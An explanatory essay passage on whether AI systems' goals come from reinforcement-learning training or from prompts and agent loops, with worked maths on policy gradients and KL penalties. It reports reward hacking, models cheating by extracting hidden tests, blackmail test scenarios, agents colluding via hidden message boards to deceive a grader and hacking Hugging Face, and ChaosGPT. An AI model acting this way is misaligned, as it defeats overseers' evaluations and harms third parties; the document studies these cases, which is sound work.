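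A system can learn a good deal from recordings, as the robot arm's world model did, but recordings mostly show what other agents chose to do. A system that learns by acting can repeatedly try something unusual, see it fail and adjust, whereas the Scientist AI would need new data and another round of training. This limitation matters little for a guardrail or a forecaster, which only has to judge what others propose. It could be a serious handicap in long tasks like running a business or debugging a large program, where an agent keeps getting into situations that nobody has recorded.

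Judging by its *Research* page, LawZero has not yet published a test of these ideas on a working Scientist AI, but the page leaves out the 2026 safety paper and may be missing other work too. The only experimental paper listed there concerns existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's activations at one sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed, and the models often answered with perfect accuracy. This may bear on whether a model can tell that it is being trained, but it doesn't test LawZero's design.

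Bengio plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion adjustable values, and separately to retrain existing models using his objective and recast data. He hopes to show that deception decreases without a loss of ability. Retraining an existing model would be much cheaper, but the guarantee wouldn't apply, because the mathematics requires a network that starts from random values. A company that wanted the guarantee would have to pay to train a full-sized model from scratch. LawZero can't afford that, having raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview.

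## The view that training supplies the missing goal

LawZero avoids reinforcement learning because rewarding results can create goals that were never in the data. Some researchers think this is already happening to the models people use every day. Reward changes what a model tends to write, but researchers disagree about whether it also gives the model a goal that it will pursue in situations its training never covered.

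### How a reward changes a network

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a network with adjustable values θ produces the output y, and let r(y) be the reward for that output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the standard objective of reinforcement learning as the average reward over the model's own outputs:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) × r(y)

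Training moves θ in the direction that raises J fastest. The slope of π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) times the slope of its logarithm, so that direction, known as the policy gradient, is

∇J(θ) = average of r(y) × ∇log π_θ(y), over outputs y that the model writes

The corresponding direction for pre-training is

average of ∇log π_θ(x), over texts x in the training data

In both cases, ∇log π_θ is the direction in which to change θ to make a given text more probable. Pre-training takes its texts from a fixed collection and gives them all equal weight. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text and r(y) multiplies the step. Suppose the model writes a program and a computer tests it. If the program passes, r(y) might be 1, and the network becomes more likely to write similar programs. If it fails, r(y) might be 0, and that program doesn't change the network. The effects of an output change the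 network only through r(y), which is why LawZero's rule of consequence invariance excludes rewards of this kind.

Those effects may be quite limited. In the usual method for training chat assistants, the reward comes from a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward therefore depends on predicted approval, not on what happens to the person who follows the model's advice.

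Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's company. The model gives a cautious answer with probability 0.7, a pleasing one with probability 0.2, and a manipulative one, which plays on his fear of missing out, with probability 0.1. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2, because the raters in this invented example enjoy being persuaded. The average reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. If training can adjust each answer's score separately, a policy-gradient step changes the score in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average:

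| Answer | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.28 |
| Pleasing | 0.2 | +0.6 | +0.12 |
| Manipulative | 0.1 | +1.6 | +0.16 |

The manipulative answer is the rarest at first, but its score rises the most. Further pre-training on text with these answers in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 would, on average, leave all three scores unchanged, because the network already matches the data.

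### What the model becomes

If training did nothing but maximise average reward, the model would end up giving the manipulative answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse", and they list tasks from translation to story generation in which similar training made text more repetitive and less fluent. Developers often guard against it by adding a penalty for moving away from the base model, π_0:

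objective = average reward − β × D(π_θ, π_0)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y)/π_0(y)) over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

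To use the formula, multiply each answer's base probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. With β at 0.5, the three answers come out like this:

| Answer | Base probability | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Pleasing | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.19 |
| Manipulative | 0.1 | 54.60 | 5.46 | 0.71 |

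*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Let π* be the model in the formula and Z the total of the products, which is 7.64 here. Substituting the formula into the definition of D turns the objective into

β log Z − β × D(π_θ, π*)

The first part is the same for every model, and D(π_θ, π*) is zero only when π_θ equals π*, so every other model scores lower. In the example, the objective is 1.02 for π*, 0.85 for a model that always manipulates, and 0.40 for the base model.

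The model's choice has reversed. Taking logarithms shows what reversed it:

log(manipulative/cautious) = log(0.1/0.7) + (2 − 0)/0.5 = −1.95 + 4 = 2.05

The −1.95 comes from pre-training and the 4 comes from the reward, which turns odds of 7 to 1 against manipulation into nearly 8 to 1 in favour. The reward adds no information about whether the company is sound or how the man will react. If the raters had disliked manipulation and given rewards of 0, −1 and −2, the same base model would have given the cautious answer 96% of the time. The strength of the effect also depends on β, which developers choose. With β at 2, the cautious answer would still be the most likely, with a probability of 0.54.

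Knowledge and preference are this easy to separate in the example only because the base model is assumed to know already how to manipulate someone. When a model is rewarded for writing a program that passes its tests, the reward also provides evidence that the program works. Training on that reward teaches the network something about programming and also makes it favour passing tests, so it is harder to treat a trained model's knowledge and preferences as separate parts.

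Korbak and colleagues prefer to describe the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, which is an assumption that the model scores well on the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same result in discussing how to make predictors safe. On the Bayesian reading, a model that has gone through reinforcement learning is still predicting text, but the text is now that of someone whose answers score well. This would fit Janus's view that the goals belong to the character.

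The mathematics fits both descriptions equally well. A network that predicts what a high-scoring adviser would say and one that wants high scores could give the same probabilities to every answer in training. The formula also describes an ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

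### When training builds something that searches

A model that manipulates one man about his savings has a preference only in a narrow sense. To count as pursuing a goal, it would have to find ways to bring about the result it prefers in new situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known account of how training might produce such a network.

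Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for one that does well by an objective represented inside the system. People have optimised the shape of a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. A trained network could be like the bottle cap, with a large stock of habits that happened to earn reward. It could also run a search of its own, as a chess program does, and they call such a network a "mesa-optimiser".

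The paper's main argument that training might produce such a search is that a general method for working out what to do takes up less of a network's capacity than a separate habit for every situation. It can also handle new situations where stored habits fail, so training on varied tasks may favour it. But searching takes time, and a network that must answer quickly, or that does only one narrow job, may do better with habits. The paper sets out conditions that make learned search more or less likely, but does not show that it must appear.

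The objective inside the network may also differ from the reward. Suppose developers train a network to get out of mazes, and every exit in the training mazes has a green door. A network that searches for exits and one that searches for green doors would earn the same rewards, so r(y) would strengthen them equally. Developers couldn't tell which one they had trained until they tested it in a maze with a green door that wasn't an exit. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which a network understands that it is in training and behaves well so that developers won't change its objective.

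Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect AI systems to have goals of this kind. The book's companion site argues that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that their only methods reward any cheating that goes uncaught during training. It adds that AIs tend to become "more driven" as training makes them more effective. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. In another, GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. These examples are good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence that a model has goals of its own, because in both cases the model was getting past an obstacle to a task that people had set.

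### Long tasks and wanting

Soares had earlier argued that persistence is most of what matters. His essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) responds to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. He uses "wanting" in the behavioural sense, which he illustrates with a blender. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to talk as though it did, whatever was going on inside.

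When Soares wrote, models were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares thinks these were more or less the same fact. Long projects keep running into unforeseen problems, so a system can finish one only if it keeps returning to the same target after each setback, which is what he means by wanting. He admits that the point seems almost tautological.

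He then claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they later invented contraception. If an AI similarly came to want something other than its training target, it would treat an engineer trying to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

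Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He argued that a system may be very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. If it can say just as well which action would maximise Y, it may simply be good at predicting the results of actions. Connecting its answers to machinery that carries them out would create a system that pursues X, but the user could redirect that system by changing the question. Christiano pointed out that worries about AI depend on people being unable to control what a system wants. He thought Soares had defined wanting so broadly that it covered systems people can control easily, and had then drawn conclusions about systems they can't.

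Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can get a complete plan for a long project in advance, because it could go too many ways. Even a chess adviser can't list all its moves before the game starts. It has to keep answering as the game develops, and he thought that calling such a system an adviser was little reassurance. But, as others replied, a user can repeat the question after every move, and it isn't obvious that a system consulted a hundred times wants to win any more than one consulted once.

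The basis for the reward also matters. One participant imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour's work by how promising it looks. The model would be rewarded for impressing the rater within the hour, so training might give it the goal of winning approval, or hardly any goal, rather than the goal of making the project succeed. Training on the final result would tie the reward to the project's success, but each attempt would take six months to produce a single reward.

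Christiano is right that a system's skill at finding means doesn't determine what it wants. But his argument depends on users being able to redirect the system, and he expected training to weaken that ability in some cases. He predicted that a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. A good test would therefore be whether models keep pursuing a high score by means their instructions forbid. A later review of Soares's essay raises the hopeful possibility that a system might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, with the second desire strong enough to prevail when the two conflict.

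### Knowing about reward without seeking it

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions the assumption that a system trained on reward will try to get reward. In the policy gradient, reward is a multiplier that developers apply from outside the network. It strengthens whatever computation led to the output, and the network doesn't need to represent the reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the AI is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Suppose the AI later works out that the button presses change it, and that it could get unlimited reward by pressing the button itself. Training has never strengthened any plan to press the button, so this knowledge gives the AI no reason to try. Turner's argument in effect applies the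 inertness claim to facts about reward.

Turner's argument doesn't rule out systems that come to seek reward, because it depends on what the network was computing when the reward arrived. An AI that tidies a room can do well without representing the person who judges it, but an AI that writes programs for an automatic grader may do better if it works out how the grader operates, especially when the grader has flaws. In that case, training would strengthen reasoning about the grader, and the model might well end up aiming at the grader's approval.

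"Training rewarded this behaviour" and "the model seeks reward" are therefore separate claims, and the first can be true without the second. Consider a model that has learned to pass programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into its code. At least three things could explain this, and two changes to the set-up would help to tell them apart (assuming the model believes what it is told):

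| What training produced | The usual trick no longer works | The grader gives full marks for admitting that a task is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | Tries it anyway | Still writes in the answers |
| A goal of passing the tests | Looks for another trick | Still writes in the answers |
| A goal of getting a high score | Looks for another trick | Admits that the task is impossible |

Even the model in the last row might not aim for reward in the strict sense of the number that multiplies an update in training. A released model may no longer receive updates, but it can still try to score well with whatever seems to be judging its work.

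### Cheating in the laboratory

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training in November 2025. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that the models could cheat on. The models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged research on AI safety and reasoned about harmful goals, none of which had anything to do with programming tests.

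Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment in a simpler form with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by making the program stop before any test ran or by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The instructions included hints about both methods. Training lasted only 24 steps, but in the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was doing so nearly every time by the end.

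The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model learns that its company is about to install a system that detects AI misbehaviour, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In another, a model that trades shares will get more money to manage if one more human colleague breaks the rules, and it could invent a violation. Models that had learned to cheat did worse on the combined tests than models that had not, including those trained on a version of the problems with the tricks removed.

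The reward explains the cheating, but it doesn't directly explain the blackmail, since nobody rewarded the models for that. A simple desire for reward wouldn't explain the whole pattern either. Jose and Stastny trained other models with an added instruction that called reward hacking acceptable in this case. These models also cheated, but on the other tests they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Both sets of cheating models earned the same reward for the same trick, yet they developed different tendencies. This fits the theory of Marks and colleagues that each training example is evidence about what kind of character the model is playing.

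This remedy may not work everywhere. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it on the models they tested. The experiments also used tasks that invited cheating, and Jose and Stastny's version included hints, so it doesn't show how readily a model would find ways to cheat by itself.

### Cheating in a commercial model

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found a great deal of unprompted cheating (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its preliminary submissions to reveal the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected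 answer.

The cheating made it nearly impossible to measure the model's ability. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on what METR did with the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
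| Leave it out | about 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest would describe a model very different from those Soares's critics had in mind in 2023, and persistence has grown along with ability, much as he expected. The cheating was also varied, so a single fixed habit is unlikely to explain it. We can't tell from this variety whether the model wanted to pass the tests or to get a high score, because in these tasks the same tricks achieved both. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the kind of control that Christiano described may be possible.

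METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. It thinks OpenAI would probably also have noticed more dangerous tendencies, partly because OpenAI avoids training on the model's written reasoning, which puts less pressure on the model to disguise that reasoning. But METR warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. The policy gradient could cause this, because if a monitor lowers the reward only for the cheating it catches, training strengthens the cheating it misses.

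### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks after METR's evaluation. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their findings are in Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a target program by using one particular flaw, and the instructions ruled out other methods. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be beaten in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system. About 1,200 agents used this message board over several days, and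 roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had found a way to work out the secret codes within hours. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject any code obtained improperly. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to deceive the grader, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read their records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes straight away.

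This is hard to explain as a habit or as a desire for the codes themselves. The agents already had the codes and kept going because they had a false belief about how someone would score them. Of the cases described here, this is the strongest evidence that a model can represent a grader and act to satisfy it. It also fits Christiano's prediction that systems trained to earn high reward will come to want reward or something close to it.

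Other behaviour is harder to explain if each agent wanted only its own high score. Some agents ran experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk. This may be partly because recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left, or told them that they had already spoiled their chances. But the investigators also found that agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". Many joined the attack although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. This inclination may also come from training, since one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

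Levine's reading, that the goal came from another AI agent, fits most of the participants. On the main day of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly took part, often after reading what others had posted there. But Levine's reading doesn't explain why the first agents were looking for ways to cheat before the board existed. People had given them the goal of passing the test, the tasks were impossible to complete by permitted means, and something made the agents keep trying instead of reporting failure. The immediate goal may have come from other agents, while the persistence came from training.

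It is still unclear whether training supplied the goal. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it. The Hugging Face investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse about 1,300 very long records.

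OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If the messages helped those agents get higher scores, the policy gradient would have strengthened the behaviour that led to the scores, including looking for other agents and asking them for help. This could have happened without OpenAI intending it or the agents wanting reward at the start.

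## The view that a prompt and a loop supply the missing goal

A prompt and a scaffold can supply a goal, so a model can behave like an agent even if training gave it no goals of its own. People who hold this view can accept that a predictor has no preferences, but they think this offers little protection because adding a goal takes so little work.

### A program of a few lines

Apart from the code that performs each action, this is a complete scaffold:

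```
task = "Find the cheapest direct train to York on Friday and write its departure time in trip.txt"
history = ""
repeat up to 10 times:
    action = model(task + history)
    if action is "finish": stop
    result = carry_out(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

The fourth line sends the model some text and gets back a continuation. A real program would also tell the model which actions it can request. An invented run might go like this:

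| Round | What the model writes | What the program adds to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search: York, Friday | Error: use station codes |
| 2 | search: YRK, Friday | 08:15 direct £31; 09:02 one change £18; 10:40 direct £24 |
| 3 | write "10:40" in trip.txt | Saved |
| 4 | finish | (the program stops) |

Before the first round, the goal is only a sentence in the program, which copies it into the model's input each round. The model has to take the goal into account when computing the next action, because a record of someone looking for the cheapest train continues differently from a record of someone looking for the earliest. The code that carries out actions has no goal and would delete trip.txt if the model output that action. If the user changes "cheapest" to "earliest", the model should write "08:15" in round 3, even though its weights are unchanged.

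The system kept going after the error in round 1, so in a small way it wants the departure time in the behavioural sense. The loop only gives the model another turn. The persistence comes from the model, which predicts that a competent person would correct the station code and try again.

### From ReAct to ChaosGPT

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) popularised this kind of loop. It used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without changing the model's weights. For tasks that involved acting, the prompt contained one or two worked examples followed by a new task. Besides actions, the model could write "thoughts", such as a list of the remaining steps. The program didn't act on these but kept them in the history, where they could affect later predictions.

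One test, ALFWorld, is a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The model completed 71% of 134 new games with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average across all six. A system trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of task completed 37%. In a simulated online shop, the model bought an item that met every requirement 40% of the time. A system trained by imitation and reinforcement learning did so 29% of the time, and human experts did so 60% of the time.

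With a written goal and a loop, the model could work on a task, but not reliably. On a question-answering test, it sometimes kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's success mainly to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and reports that even replacing words with synonyms could worsen its performance.

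In March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a main objective and up to five smaller goals. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, published in The New Atlantis, a user describes entering one goal and watching the program write its own instructions. It would continue until it finished or the user's money for model calls ran out. A "continuous mode" came with a warning that the program might run forever or do things the user wouldn't normally authorise.

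Someone soon used AutoGPT to create ChaosGPT, whose goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. According to Futurism, it could browse the internet, run code and consult other AI agents. It searched for the most destructive weapons and posted threats on Twitter. It also tried to recruit an agent running GPT-3.5, which replied that it stood for peace and kept refusing when ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming.

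Other people were using AutoGPT at the time to compare headphones, so the difference in behaviour came from what the user had typed. A typed goal doesn't always determine what an agent does, though. The second agent refused because training had given the character it was playing some resistance. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* noted that such agents planned poorly and repeated their mistakes, but warned that a single malicious person could pose a serious risk. ChaosGPT failed because its model was weak at long tasks, and that weakness was temporary.

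By 2026 developers were using far better models in much the same loop. In *CutVerse* (2026), a test of agents on media-editing software, the program gives the model a screenshot and the task instruction at every step, and the model replies with a click, a keystroke or a drag. In *Cutscene Agent* (2026), a model directs the making of animated 3D scenes and assigns work to other agents, each with its own written instructions, permitted tools and maximum number of turns. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, was instrumental in creating itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July were also language models running in scaffolds.

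### Asking a predictor for a score

Language models learn from people who had goals, so it is hard to tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the prompt. A simpler system avoids this difficulty. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network on recordings of games and simulated robots, writing each recording as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here, s is the situation, a is the recorded player's action, and R is the total score from that point to the end. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it. Training gives good actions no more weight than bad ones.

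To make the network act, a user types in a desired score as the first R. The network predicts an action, and the program carries it out, subtracts any points won from the desired score, and repeats. If the user asks for 10 and the first action wins 3, the next request is for 7.

In a game called Key-to-Door, the player has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. Reaching the door earns a point only if the player has the key. Chen and colleagues trained several systems on 10,000 recordings of random moves:

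| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.1% |
| Imitating all the recordings | 1.6% |
| A standard reinforcement learning method (CQL) | 13.3% |
| Imitating only successful recordings | 95.1% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for success | 94.6% |

The moves in these recordings were random, so the model had no aims to pick up from its data, unlike the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which could pick up the players' aims. The requested score turned this predictor of random moves into a system that nearly always fetches the key and reaches the door.

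On every task where Chen and colleagues varied the requested score, a lower request tended to produce a lower score, so the network doesn't simply favour high scores either. In the video game Pong and two simulated walking and running tasks, the score almost exactly matched the request. A system that wanted to win at Pong would not play worse because the requested score was lower.

Decision Transformer did about as well as CQL on three of four Atari games. On the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and CQL scored 104, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Asking Decision Transformer for a high score may also achieve little more than imitating the best recordings. Across the simulated robot tasks, it averaged 56.1, while imitating only the top tenth of the recordings averaged 56.7. But on the Atari games, where there was much less data, Decision Transformer did far better than selective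 imitation.

### Copying lucky gamblers

Asking a predictor for an outcome is different from having it choose the action most likely to bring the outcome about. By Bayes' rule, an ideal Decision Transformer picks its next action with probability

P(action | score, situation) ∝ P(action | situation) × P(score | situation, action)

The first factor on the right is how often the recorded players took the action, and the second is how often the requested score followed. Neither measures how badly the action turned out when that score did not follow.

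Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a gambling game. The recorded players chose equally often among three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. Of the recordings that ended with a score of 1, two-thirds therefore used the safe action and one-third the gamble. A network asked for a score of 1 copies these proportions, and its average result is

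2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data won't help, because the network already correctly predicts what players who scored 1 did. Paster and colleagues instead grouped recordings by what the players did, leaving out luck, and labelled each group with its average score. Trained on these labels, the network scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling game, compared with −0.02 for ordinary Decision Transformer.

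The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a different problem as the method's central limitation. The network may struggle to combine a good start from one recording with a good finish from another if no recording contains both.

A language model in a loop could make the gambler's mistake too. If someone asks it to continue the diary of an investor who became rich, the most accurate continuation might well include a reckless bet that happened to pay off. The request makes the model act as though it had a goal, but the model may pursue that goal less effectively than a system that compares the average results of its options.

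### Three places to put control

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language-model agent as a predictive core joined to an engineered controller. The core writes plans and requests actions. The controller builds the prompts, keeps the memory, grants permissions, and determines when to retry or stop. The title refers to Descartes' separation of mind and body, but the paper makes no claim about minds. It contrasts these agents with brains, which evolved to control bodies and predict as part of that control.

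The paper treats the location of control as a choice and compares three design paths:

| Path | Where control sits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | With people and institutions | Helps with planning and checking without acting by itself | People may trust bad advice |
| Cartesian agents | Split between the model and the program around it | Quick to build, and easy to log and restrict | Sensitive to small changes in the program, and errors build up |
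| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the trained network | Should adapt better when things go wrong | Hard to restrict or inspect |

Drexler's services and LawZero's predictor belong to the first path. The paper puts LeCun's design in the third, even though that design keeps the world model separate from the module that scores discomfort. The paper's distinction is therefore between what developers train and what they program, which isn't always the same as the distinction between knowledge and goals. In the train example, the two distinctions roughly coincide, because the model contains the knowledge about trains and the program contains the goal.

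The model's goal may also differ from the program's without anyone noticing. The paper points out that the model and the program around it are separate however developers trained the model. A model that has gone through heavy reinforcement learning may therefore have a goal of its own while the program states a different one. Developers are also increasingly training models on the results of long sequences of actions. The model then learns for itself which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors, all of which the program used to decide. According to the paper, control is likely to keep moving into the network unless people deliberately resist this.

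### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern's case that agents will replace tools begins with speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time for each decision, making the AI infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the whole process. The person may eventually make the results worse too. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

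Gwern also claims, less obviously, that agents will be better at learning and prediction. Researchers who choose each experiment based on earlier results can often reach an answer with a fraction of the data. An AI that chooses what to study, how long to think and when to look something up should gain in the same way. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

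Experiments by Yao and colleagues show why that assumption matters. On a fact-checking test, letting the model search Wikipedia raised its accuracy from 56.3% with reasoning alone to 60.9%. On a test of harder questions, searching lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4%. Methods that switched between searching and reasoning did best on both tests.

Many of the choices Gwern describes, such as which part of an image to examine closely, are also internal to a computation, so the objection to Yudkowsky's argument about search applies to them too. Gwern would answer that no sharp boundary separates a computation from its surroundings, and that controlling more of the layers in between brings more benefit. That is a good reason to expect developers to keep giving their systems control over more things, but not to expect the systems to extend their control by themselves.

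The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that he had never doubted that agents would be useful or that people would build them. His point was about specialisation, since he thinks it is hard to beat prediction on a fixed dataset as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a predictor that had used 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot. Developers have greatly increased reinforcement learning since then, so the figure no longer describes models in general. Barak and Gwern could both be right, because an agent can get most of its ability from static prediction. Barak's picture even makes the safety problem more pressing, since it implies that someone who has the predictor already has nearly everything an agent needs.

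Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent. A reader objected that nobody would expect this of an AI told to do one limited thing and stop. Another participant answered that an AI can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to make it into an agent. Such a plan is now quite ordinary, though Armstrong had supposed it might be complicated. If someone asks a language model for the best way to track train prices, a sensible answer is a script that calls a language model every morning. Another reader asked how to stop people from adding a little more agency each time it seemed like a good idea.

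### A goal that people can read and replace

A goal in a prompt has advantages over one in a network's weights because anyone with access to the program can read, change or delete it, and can see what the model does next. In ReAct, a person could also change what the model did by editing one of its thoughts partway through a task. This is a practical version of Christiano's argument against Soares, since the user redirects the system by changing the question. *Mind The Gap* (2026) similarly advises regulators to consider the permissions that limit an agent's actions. It describes being "agentic" as a property of behaviour that comes from a loop and a set of tools.

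How easily the goal can be replaced depends partly on how long the loop has been running. If the user changes "cheapest" to "earliest" in the task after round 2, the history still contains a search for trains, which suits either goal. After two hundred rounds, the history might contain plans, notes and half-finished work for the old goal, and a good predictor would use them as evidence of what the agent is trying to do. Messages from other agents can also enter the history, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, and someone who reads only the task would not see them.

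The written task also leaves most preferences unstated, such as whether the agent may guess a password to get a lower fare. The model has to fill this gap from what it has learned, so even an agent with a perfectly clear prompt depends on tendencies in its weights. Reading the prompt shows what someone asked for, which may be only a small part of what the agent will do.

Developers can test where an agent's goal comes from by changing the task halfway through. If the agent drops the old goal at once, even after a long history, the goal was mostly in the text. If it keeps returning to the old goal after they have also cleared the history, the weights are the next place to look. Switching off the loop is a simpler way to stop the agent, since the model then does nothing until someone calls it again. That works only while people control every place where the model is running.

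### The component and the whole system

Researchers may disagree about whether a loop makes a "real" agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. But by the behavioural standard, which does not require the network inside to have preferences, the program that finds a train is already a weak agent, and a program that runs a business for months would be a strong one.

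What the whole system wants matters most when the results of its actions go straight back to the model and nobody reviews them. The system can then correct its own failures and keep going, so it may achieve the goal in its prompt against the wishes of people it has never dealt with. If a person reads every action and decides whether to perform it, she is part of the system too, and her preferences help determine what it does. But she may provide little oversight if she approves hundreds of actions a day.

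Whether a harmful goal comes from the prompt or the weights matters more to anyone responsible for many systems at once. A company might run one network in a million loops, each with its own task. A harmful task in one prompt affects only that loop, and someone can delete it. A tendency in the weights to cheat when a task is impossible would affect every loop given an impossible task, whatever the task is about. But a network without that tendency would still follow a fraudster's prompt as readily as an accountant's, so its developers would need to control who can write the prompts.

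## People who know the consequences and are not moved by them

An engineer can delete the task from a scaffold without changing what the model knows. Nobody can remove a healthy person's motivation this way, and people act on what they know so routinely that it is hard to tell whether their knowledge and motivation are separate. Hume argued that they are, but he relied on reasoning and everyday examples. Neurologists have more direct evidence from patients whose brain damage seems to spare their knowledge of an action's consequences while changing whether they act on it. This can happen after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower and inner part of the frontal lobes, or to the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain that help to select and start actions.

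### A man who could list his options

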